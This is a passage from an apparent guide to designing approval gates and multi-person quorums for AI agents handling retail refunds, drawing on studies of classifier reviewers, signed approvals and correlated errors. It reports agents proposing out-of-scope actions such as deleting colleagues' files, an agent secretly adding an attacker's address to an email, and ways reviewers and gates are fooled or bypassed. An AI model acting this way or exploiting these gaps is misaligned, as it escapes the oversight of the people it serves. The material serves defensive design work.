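| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false denials but also lets through some dangerous actions the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

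In the August article, the classifier missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. On attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These tests are too different from the March ones to show how much the classifier improved overall. The article also gives no new rate of false denials, which makes the 11% harder to judge, since a classifier can miss fewer commands by blocking more of them.

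Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The sessions weren't randomly assigned, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

In a team, the classifier also reviews each handoff. The receiving agent gets the coordinator's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever the coordinator asks for would otherwise look authorised. When the receiving agent returns its work, the classifier reviews everything that agent did. If it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results.

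Claude Code hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits catch an agent that keeps trying actions the rules forbid. They don't help when the classifier wrongly approves an action, because only denials trigger them.

OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests with synthetic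 cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it also reads tool results, which gives it more facts but exposes it to any instructions hidden in them.

Yang and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code independently, and the results were much worse. Their tasks included clearing out old files and cancelling jobs, and the requests often left the limits unstated. A user might ask for the removal of old files from a range of tickets, and the agent would propose deleting a colleague's. The table gives the share of such out-of-scope actions that each reviewer approved, before and after Yang and colleagues added the limits to the request:

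| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Approved under the original request | Approved once the limits were stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

These percentages come from replaying recorded actions. In the live runs, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result, so the reviewers had little chance of applying it. Stating the limits also reduced false denials to between 2% and 3%.

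This explains much of the difference from Anthropic's 89%. The testers' commands were obviously dangerous, while deleting a file is wrong only if it belongs to someone else. A wrongful refund is more like deleting a file, so a classifier at the refund desk would need the retailer's written limits and facts about the order. In a version of the test that used several models, reviewers given the limits missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. The gate can supply the order facts from the order database without passing on the text of a stranger's email.

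A reviewer may read the limits correctly and still approve an action that exceeds them. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. The retailer should have its reviewer block any action that lacks permission, however small the harm looks.

### People, classifiers or both

Wang and colleagues argue that only people know some of what a reviewer needs to know, so a more capable model still wouldn't have that information. For example, the supervisor may remember that Jana phoned that morning about her new card. This is a strong argument for asking people about unclear cases, but it doesn't show that they will judge hundreds of ordinary ones well.

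The argument for classifiers is that they don't tire and can review every action. Trębacz and colleagues add that constant prompts weaken security by driving users to switch the controls off. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely, so close supervision may not make up for loosened controls.

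If a company uses both a human reviewer and a classifier, the result depends heavily on how it combines their decisions. In Anthropic's study, blocking every command that either the tester rejected or the classifier flagged would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had instead made the final decision on the commands the classifier flagged, and had answered as they did, only 137 would have been stopped. People might pay more attention to a few flagged requests than to a stream of routine ones, but the study didn't test this.

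Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar arrangement. People with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the participants. That group blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, so having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Some of the oversteps were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed them. Eighteen actions may also be too few for fatigue to matter.

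A third group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. It chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps sent to it for a decision. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the retailer should write a "never" rule for any action it already knows it would refuse.

At the refund desk, the fixed rules should decide first. A classifier can then check the requests that need a supervisor for problems and block some of those requests, but it shouldn't approve anything that the table reserves for a person. The supervisor should see the classifier's objections next to the evidence. It seems wiser to leave out its approvals, because a supervisor who reads that a refund looks fine would be tempted to skip the rest.

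Overruling a block should take more than the click that approves an ordinary action. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a specific denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. The retailer could require the supervisor to give a written reason. Anthropic still advises users of its classifier to personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

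## Requiring several people to approve one action

If a supervisor wrongly approves Jana's $340 refund, the retailer loses $340. The same mistake on a $20,000 refund costs far more, and the larger sum gives a thief much more reason to deceive, bribe or impersonate the supervisor. The retailer's table therefore requires two of three approvers to agree to any refund above $5,000.

Such a *k*-of-*n* rule requires approval from at least *k* of *n* named people. Here *k* = 2 and *n* = 3, so any two of the three can approve a refund while the third is on holiday. If *k* equals *n*, a single absence blocks every refund. If *k* is 1, anyone on the list can approve alone, so the list only divides up the work.

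### Existing two-person rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this practice in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, under the name dual authorization. The control, which appears in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve whichever privileged commands or other actions the organisation selects. It is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. NIST also asks organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety depends on an immediate response.

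The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule too, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in camera footage. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have each confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exclude many of the most likely users from the rule. The recital behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

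This rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Older guides may give an earlier date, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act in July 2026. The two-person rule doesn't apply to refunds, whatever their size.

Snowflake, whose cloud service stores and analyses other companies' data, offers a closer model for the refund desk. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, customers can require several approvals before an administrator turns off a user's second login factor, deactivates encryption keys or grants administrator rights. This is mainly to guard against ransomware, since an attacker who took over one administrator's account could otherwise lock the whole company out of its data.

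When an administrator tries one of these commands, Snowflake blocks it, asks for a written reason and emails the approvers. After they approve, the administrator has to run the same command again. The default is two approvals, but the administrator's own vote counts if they are on the list of approvers, so only one other person has to agree. If a customer lowered the minimum to one and still counted the administrator's vote, the administrator could approve the change alone. Snowflake advises customers to require at least two approvals under every rule. It also bars software accounts from approving anything, a restriction the refund desk should copy for its agents.

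### A $20,000 refund, step by step

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) describes a procedure for approving actions that AI agents propose, modeled on the two-person rule for releasing nuclear weapons and moving large sums of money. EP-QUORUM is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It comes from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and the Task Force has not adopted it as a standard. The retailer can still use it as a checklist because it defines each check precisely enough to test. The details below follow revision 04, from September 2026.

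Suppose a hotel chain returns 40 coffee machines that cost $500 each. The payments agent proposes a refund of $20,000 to the account that paid for them. The possible approvers are Amir from finance, Beth from the warehouse and Carl from customer service. In EP-QUORUM's format, the retailer's policy looks like this:

```
{ "mode": "threshold",
  "required": 2,
  "approvers": [
    { "role": "finance",   "approver": "amir" },
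    { "role": "warehouse", "approver": "beth" },
    { "role": "service",   "approver": "carl" } ],
  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 3600 }
```

1. The gate writes the refund down as a structured record, with the order number, the sum, the receiving account, the agent that proposed it and the policy version. It then computes a *hash* of the record, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. If anyone changes the sum or one digit of the account number, the hash no longer matches.
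2. Each manager receives a separate request. It contains the hash, the manager's name, an expiry time and the name of the payment service that will act on the approval.
3. Amir's phone displays the refund from the record itself, not from an agent's description of it. Amir confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the request with a key stored on it. The company that runs the approval software doesn't have this key, so it can't forge Amir's approval. Beth does the same on her own phone.
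4. The approval software checks each signature as it arrives and turns away any that don't fit.
5. The payment service repeats all the checks, because the approval software might be faulty or compromised. If they pass and no other rule blocks the refund, the service marks the approval as used and pays.

Each request also contains two random numbers. One is unique to that manager's request. The other identifies this attempt to get the refund approved and is the same in every manager's request. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the draft on which EP-QUORUM builds, explains that the shared number prevents anyone from combining approvals from different attempts. Without it, an attacker could combine Amir's approval from an attempt that lapsed on Monday with Beth's from a new attempt on Tuesday.

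These are the checks in steps 4 and 5:

| Check | The hotel chain's refund | What the check stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid signatures | Amir's and Beth's signatures are genuine | A forged approval |
| Same exact action | Both cover the hash of this refund | An approval meant for another refund |
| Eligible roles | Both managers are on the list, in the roles stated | A genuine signature from a manager who isn't on the list |
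| Distinct people | Amir and Beth are different people, and neither proposed the refund | One manager approving twice |
| Distinct keys | Each used a different key | One phone registered under two names |
| Threshold | The policy needs two approvals and there are two | Payment after only one approval |
| Time window | The software issued the requests at 10:04 and 10:11 | A late approval added to an old one |
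| Single use | Nobody has used this approval before | A second payment of $20,000 |

One invalid signature makes the quorum fail, even if enough valid ones remain. Step 4 therefore also protects honest customers, because it keeps an invalid signature from spoiling two valid ones. Like the gate, the payment service fails closed, so it doesn't pay if, for example, the list of revoked keys is unavailable.

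The payment service also needs its own copy of the policy. Otherwise an attacker could send a single approval together with a false policy that requires only one.

It also needs a reliable directory of the managers' keys. Schrock wants the retailer to control this directory, because a supplier that controlled it could register its own key under Beth's name. The distinct-keys check can't detect one person who has registered two phones under two names, so the retailer has to verify people's identities when it registers their keys.

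The time window limits how long an attacker has to influence a second manager after the first has signed. EP-QUORUM's default is 15 minutes. The retailer's earlier estimate allowed each approver 15 minutes just to read a large refund, so its policy sets the window to an hour, and each request should stay valid for at least that long. The window check relies on times written in the requests, which somebody could backdate, so the payment service also has to enforce the expiry times by its own clock. Snowflake gives approvers three days by default and the administrator three more to run the command. This is convenient for people with other work, but it also gives an attacker more time.

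### Any two approvers, or a fixed order

The retailer's policy uses *threshold mode*, in which any two of the three managers can approve, in any order. EP-QUORUM also has an *ordered mode*, in which people must approve in the order they are listed. This suits cases where one decision depends on another. For example, Beth could confirm that the 40 machines had arrived before Amir approved the payment. For such cases, Schrock recommends showing each approver what the earlier ones decided.

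In ordered mode, however, a two-of-three rule requires approval from the first two people on the list. If Beth and Amir come first, Carl can't stand in when either of them is absent.

It is also harder to prove the order than to count signatures. Ordinary ordered mode only checks that the names match the list and that the stated times increase. A stronger, optional version links each approval to the one before it, but until revision 04 this link had a flaw. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the requests to the first and second approver, *s*₁ the first approver's signature and *h* the hash function:

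- up to revision 03, *r*₂ contained *h*(*r*₁);
- since revision 04, *r*₂ contains *h*(*r*₁, *s*₁).

Under the old design, an attacker could prepare both requests in advance, because the first request exists before anyone signs it. The attacker could then get Amir to sign first and present the result as if Beth had. In the record, Amir would appear to have relied on an inspection by Beth that had not taken place. Under the new design, nobody can prepare Amir's request until Beth has signed, unless they can forge her signature or break the hash function.

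Changing the label on an approval made under the old design doesn't make it a linked one, because the managers have to sign again. The flaw didn't affect threshold mode, which makes no claim about order. Schrock has no formal proof of the repaired link, and the three programs that test it come from the same team. The link also can't show that Amir read Beth's decision before signing. Since the software can't issue Amir's request until Beth has signed, the time window has to include her reading time.

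The retailer has little reason to use ordered mode for most refunds. If it needs to confirm the machines' arrival before anyone approves the payment, the gate can check the warehouse scan before requesting the managers' approval.

### When one approver refuses

Managers sign refusals as well as approvals. In Schrock's base draft, a refused authorisation can't later be approved. But the quorum checks count only approvals. If Amir and Beth approve the refund and Carl refuses, Schrock treats Carl's refusal as evidence for the company to weigh.

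Under Snowflake's simpler rule, one rejection ends the request. The retailer should do the same. Carl may have heard from the hotel chain that it kept half the machines, and two colleagues who don't know this shouldn't be able to outvote him. This rule would also let any one of the three managers block a legitimate refund. That seems acceptable, because the hotel chain can ask again, but the retailer may not be able to recover $20,000 sent to a thief.

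Carl's refusal applies to one attempt, so an agent might propose the same refund again when he is away. The gate should compare new proposals with recent refusals and show the managers any earlier objection.

### Why pieces of a key don't count as approvals

A company can also divide a secret key among several people so that no one of them has all of it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. For two of three people, it uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a line that has this value at *x* = 0, such as

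*y* = 7 + 5*x*,

and gives Amir the point (1, 12), Beth (2, 17) and Carl (3, 22). One point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could have any value at *x* = 0. Amir and Carl together can work out the slope, (22 − 12) / (3 − 1) = 5, and then the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that works with remainders.

This protects the key if a thief steals one share. But recovering the key proves only that somebody combined two shares. Amir and Carl may have saved their shares on a server, where a script combines them for every payment. The shares also contain nothing about the hotel chain or the $20,000, and the recovered key can authorise any payment the original key could. Schrock therefore says companies must not call such a scheme quorum approval unless each person also reviews and signs the action.

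### Approving the exact content, and only once

Suppose Amir and Beth had approved "refund request 88" instead of a hash of its contents. A compromised coordinator could then change the receiving account in request 88, and both approvals would still seem to match the request. Requiring a third signature wouldn't help, because it would refer to the same editable record.

Jing found this kind of weakness in an early version of the Windows gate described in an earlier section. The gate checked that the description of an action hadn't changed since approval, but didn't check the file that the action would run. An attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and run it.

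Jing then tested 31 attacks on approvals, including altered files, forged approval numbers and attempts to use an approval for a different operation. With the full governance layer, 19 of the 31 failed (61.3%). This rose to 28 (90.3%) when the program that carried out the actions also checked the file's contents immediately before running it, with nothing else changed. In a separate test that actually ran the attacks, two of seven alterations deleted a decoy file before Jing made the fix, and none of the seven ran afterwards.

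Another problem was that approvals could be reused. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to replay an approval before each one was limited to a single use, and 100% afterward. The problem wasn't visible in the recorded decisions, because a reused approval looked like an ordinary one. Jing found it by replaying an approval, which is an easy test for the retailer to copy.

These tests covered single approvals on one computer, so they don't measure how well a quorum works. They show that the approval has to cover whatever the action depends on, as well as the action's description. If the payments agent proposes to "pay the refunds in refunds.csv", for example, the hash has to cover the contents of that file. Snowflake's documentation includes a command that activates an encryption key without naming it, so matching only the command's text wouldn't reveal whether somebody had substituted another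 key after the approval.

If two copies of the hotel chain's approved refund arrive at the same time, the payment service could check both before marking either as used, and pay twice. To enforce single use, it has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Two payment services with separate records could still each pay once, so they need a shared record.

The connection to the bank might also fail just after the service has marked the approval as used. Staff should then check whether the payment went through before asking the managers to sign again.

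### How many signers an attacker needs

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure the protection from an approval rule by its *authority cut*. This is the smallest number of compromised signers who can authorise a false claim. If 𝒬 is the collection of groups whose joint approval is enough, the authority cut is

κ = min |*Q*|, taken over every group *Q* in 𝒬.

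If Amir alone can approve a refund, κ = 1. If the rule requires any two of Amir, Beth and Carl, the groups are Amir and Beth, Amir and Carl, and Beth and Carl, so κ = 2. κ is also 2 if the rule requires Amir and Beth specifically, or any two of ten managers.

The formula takes the minimum, so the easiest route determines the result. Suppose the retailer lets its finance director approve any refund alone in an emergency. The director alone is then a sufficient group, and κ falls to 1 for every refund that can use the emergency route. Customers can usually wait for a refund, so the desk is better off without this exception.

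An attacker might also bypass the approvers by changing the list of who they are. Snowflake requires every policy to include a rule that protects the policy itself, so no single administrator can switch off the approvals. It also requires approval before anyone resets an approver's password or changes their email address through an ordinary database command. If the normal process fails in an emergency, customers can file a formal ticket asking Snowflake's support staff to intervene, but they then have to trust how the staff verify the request.

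The authority cut assumes that each signer controls a separate key that nobody can forge or borrow. If Amir and Beth keep their keys in the same password manager, one break-in could expose both. It also assumes that honest signers never approve a false claim without evidence, which is optimistic given how often the volunteers in Hossain's study approved requests that broke the rules.

### What the agents requested and what the gate ran

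The authority cut concerns which approvals an attacker can produce, not whether an agent will wait for a valid one. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a message wrongly describes a $100 expense claim as approved. The agent can request the payment, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. If it requests the payment, a gate checks the approval before the payment is made.

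They tested four models on 48 simulated tasks with choices of this kind. Each model faced 240 trials in which the claim was false and the approval invalid:

| Model | Requested the protected action | Gate executed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since every request went through a gate that rejects invalid approvals. The request rates are more informative, since two models almost never asked for the action and the other two asked in more than half of the trials. Without the gate, a company that switched from one of the first two models to one of the other two could have started making wrongful payments.

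The models could not reliably detect bad approvals. Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of defect, and only reusing an old approval made a large difference in at least three of the four models. A model can detect an old date in a message but needs more than the text to detect a forged signature.

Describing a claim's source as verified had no consistent effect either. In another experiment, three models chose what to do about 60 false claims. Llama chose the protected action 98.3% of the time with or without the description, and Claude never chose it. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero when the message included a verified source, but rose to 83.3% when it included metadata that conferred no authority.

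The path a message took made little difference if its final wording stayed the same. When agents along the way could rewrite it, the path's effect depended on the model. In one setting, GPT-5.4's rate of executed false actions differed by 33.3 percentage points between two paths, while Nemotron's didn't change. At the refund desk, the managers' signatures should therefore go straight to the payment service. The coordinator can tell the other agents that the managers approved the refund, but its message shouldn't count as proof.

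Agents can continue working after the gate refuses an action. After 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the agents a new, authoritative record of the facts, and the agents chose a safe next step every time. This result doesn't show how the agents would have behaved without the correct facts. The refund desk's gate could likewise return the current order record with each refusal.

### Valid signatures on a false claim

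Zhu and colleagues define a valid approval by three conditions, which in simplified form are:

valid = right action *and* still in date *and* enough signers.

None of EP-QUORUM's checks depends on whether the hotel chain really returned the machines. If thieves control Amir's and Beth's keys, they can sign a false statement that it did. Both signatures will be valid and refer to the exact refund, and all the checks will pass.

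A test with Llama demonstrated this on 80 tasks. None of the false claims led to an executed action when fewer signers were compromised than the authority cut, and all of them did when the number compromised equalled the cut. The result was the same for a single signer, two required signers and two of three. Only Llama was tested because the other candidate models failed a screening that partly excluded cautious behaviour. The test shows how signed falsehoods get through, but it doesn't measure how often they would in practice.

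The agent is unlikely to catch the falsehood. In another experiment, adding an authenticated approval made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false, and the increase was similar when the claim was true. Claude saw the same claim in both cases, so it had no basis for telling them apart. An agent can also be too cautious. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action for only 0.8% of true claims, compared with 3.3% of false claims that had enough compromised signers. A gate can't correct this because it only acts on requests the agent makes.

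Honest managers can also approve a fraudulent refund. If Amir and Beth both rely on the same forged delivery note, the thief can get the refund without compromising either of them. Although the money has already gone, the signatures still record who approved the refund, which helps an investigation and may deter a dishonest manager.

The best remedy is to have the gate check the facts as well as the signatures. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing both but did not test it. Before paying the hotel chain, the payment service could check the warehouse scans to confirm that all 40 machines had arrived. A thief would then need two approvals and 40 false scans. This only adds protection if Beth can't edit the scans. Otherwise, if she were compromised, she could supply both her own approval and the false evidence that persuades Amir to sign.

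## Choosing how many approvers and who they should be

Amir and Beth can be honest, guard their keys and still approve a fraudulent refund. This risk depends on how often each manager misses a bad request and whether they tend to miss the same ones. The authority cut counts the signers an attacker has to compromise, so it doesn't measure this risk.

### How often a bad request passes

Suppose each approver passes a bad request with probability *p*, and one approver's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both of two approvers have to agree, a bad request passes with probability

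*p* × *p* = *p*².

Under a two-of-three rule, it passes if all three approve, or if two approve and the other refuses. Any of the three could be the one who refuses, so the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The same formulas work for good requests if *p* is the probability that an approver accepts a good request in time. The last column of the table assumes that *p* is 95%.

The values of *p* for bad requests come from earlier sections. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, Hossain's volunteers approved 24.2% of violations when they had the most helpful evidence, and Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. None of these rates was measured in a quorum, so the results calculated from them only illustrate the formulas.

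| Rule | Bad requests passed, *p* = 11% | *p* = 24.2% | *p* = 86.4% | Good requests passed in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 11.0% | 24.2% | 86.4% | 95.0% |
| Two of two | 1.2% | 5.9% | 74.7% | 90.3% |
| Two of three | 3.4% | 14.7% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 1.4% | 64.5% | 85.7% |
| Two of five | 9.7% | 35.0% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

If approvers are as inattentive as the testers, a two-of-three rule passes more bad requests than a single reviewer does. This happens whenever *p* is above one half, because when two approvers disagree, the third is more likely to approve than refuse. A long list of approvers is risky even if they are more careful, because at *p* = 24.2%, a two-of-five rule still passes more bad requests than one approver does.

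The choice between two-of-two and two-of-three looks like a trade-off. Two-of-two blocks almost one good request in ten, while two-of-three blocks fewer than one in a hundred. But at *p* = 11%, two-of-three passes nearly three times as many bad requests, because it also passes those that one manager refused and the other two approved.

The refund desk can avoid most of this trade-off because one refusal already ends a request there. The gate can send each request to two managers, and to the third only if one of them doesn't answer. The third manager covers for an absence without giving a refused refund another chance at approval.

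Suppose each manager is available 96% of the time and, when available, approves 99% of good refunds. Together these rates give roughly the 95% in the table. At least two of the three managers are available 99.5% of the time. The desk then completes 99.5% × 0.99² = 97.6% of good refunds, and at *p* = 11% it passes 99.5% × 0.11² = 1.2% of bad ones.

### When approvers make the same mistakes

These figures are too optimistic if one forged delivery note can fool both managers. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors on bad requests. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the managers always miss the same requests. If both miss bad requests at the same rate, two-of-two passes a bad request with probability

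*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*p*².

In effect, the managers share one judgement in a fraction *ρ* of cases and decide separately in the rest. At *p* = 11% and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 6.1%, about five times the figure for independent managers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for two approvers with different miss rates:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

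Applied to Anthropic's study, this formula gives a surprisingly low correlation (*ρ*) of about 0.09. The tester and the classifier both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed 9.5%. Yet the testers added almost nothing to the classifier, because approvers who make different mistakes are useful only if each catches a fair number of bad requests.

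With three approvers, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fraud, A to D, and compare two teams:

| | Amir misses | Beth misses | Carl misses | Fraud passed by two of three | Fraud passed by three of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team 1 | A, B | A, C | A, D | 25% | 25% |
| Team 2 | A, B | A, C | B, C | 75% | 0% |

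In both teams, each manager misses half of all fraud and each pair shares one blind spot, so the correlations are identical. But a two-of-three rule lets through three times as much fraud in team 2 as in team 1. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends counting directly how often all the models fail together. On one set of mathematics problems, they all failed 5.2% of the time, about 2.5 times the rate a standard statistical model predicted.

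Cryptography can't supply these numbers. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proves that an attacker without the required keys has almost no chance of meeting an approval threshold for a robot's actions. The proof excludes perception errors, model hallucinations and software bugs, which the paper says need separate measurement.

### What hospitals have learned about double-checking

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, which is a two-of-two rule. The evidence that this prevents errors is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None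 of the 13 measured harm to patients.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it, a reduction of 29%. Even this result may be unreliable, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports and errors fell on every ward during the trial.

A later study helps explain why the benefit is so small. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses:

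| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after one nurse had given the other information that could influence the result | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Among doses that required a double-check, checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may have chosen those doses for reasons that also affected the risk, so the check itself may not explain the difference.

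The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish how well independent checking works. A simulation in Koyama's review suggests it may help. Among 43 pairs of nurses, those who checked independently caught planted errors more often than those whose partner had told them what to expect.

*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a response from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, agrees that good studies are lacking but still favours judicious use of double-checks. That seems reasonable, since most of the evidence concerns checks that weren't independent. Staff may also skip most of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

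Independent decisions are easier to arrange at the refund desk than on a busy ward. The approval software should hide Amir's decision and comments from Beth until she has decided. This is another reason to avoid ordered mode, where later approvers may see earlier decisions.

### Whether several models are better than one

Language models could act as approvers too, and they would answer within seconds, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

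The 60% figure isn't a value of *ρ*. An approver has only two possible answers, so two approvers who are both wrong about a request always agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a closer comparison. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

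*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

where *k* is the number of models. By the same formula, three such models are worth 1.7 votes, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Human panels did better, with ten people providing the equivalent of an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the human majority. The results may therefore apply better to ambiguous refunds than to obvious fraud.

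Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, the two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read in another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the retailer should test the particular models it wants to combine.

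A second model can still be useful. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three AI models reviewed software changes and missed 14.3%, 10.9% and 9.2% of the flaws. All three missed the same 2.6%, far more than the 0.14% expected if their errors were independent. But a model from a second vendor caught about two-thirds of the flaws that a Claude reviewer missed.

What approver models read may matter more than which vendor made them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 models from nine vendors as approvers. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read a card that separate software had produced from the actual tool call.

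The models caught 30% of all the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, up from none with the description. Most of these refusals were over placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real content. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

### Combining people and models

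| Quorum | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | They may know things that the system doesn't, and the company can hold them responsible | They are slow, sometimes absent, and may trust each other's judgement too much |
| Two models | They answer quickly and don't tire | They share errors, and one hidden instruction may mislead both |
| One person and one model | They are likely to make different mistakes | A thief has to deceive only one person |
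| Two people and a model that can only block | The model may catch what both people miss | It adds false denials |

The refund desk should use the last arrangement, in which the model can only block, as in single-reviewer cases. Even if the model performs badly, it can't reduce the number of people a thief has to deceive.

### Agents that approve one another

The retailer's own agents may not be independent enough to act as approvers. Suppose the payments agent proposes the hotel chain's $20,000 refund, and the coordinator asks the intake agent and the records agent to approve it. Neither proposed the refund, so the arrangement appears to satisfy separation of duties. But both rely on the coordinator's account of the case, so an attacker who controls the coordinator may be able to obtain both approvals. The agents could also take turns approving each other's requests without any of them approving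 its own.

Under a useful test proposed by Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if compromising the agent can't produce the approval. A quorum needs a stricter test: compromising any one agent, account or message shouldn't produce two approvals.

They describe two cases, both from an earlier study, that would fail. In one, two agents correctly distrusted an email that claimed to come from their owner, but then sought confirmation through the owner's account, which might have been compromised. In the other, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the same unauthorised person in the same conversation.

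Making the approvers differ from each other helps, but each kind of difference addresses only part of the problem:

| What differs | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | One administrator changes both approvers | Both owners accept the same false message |
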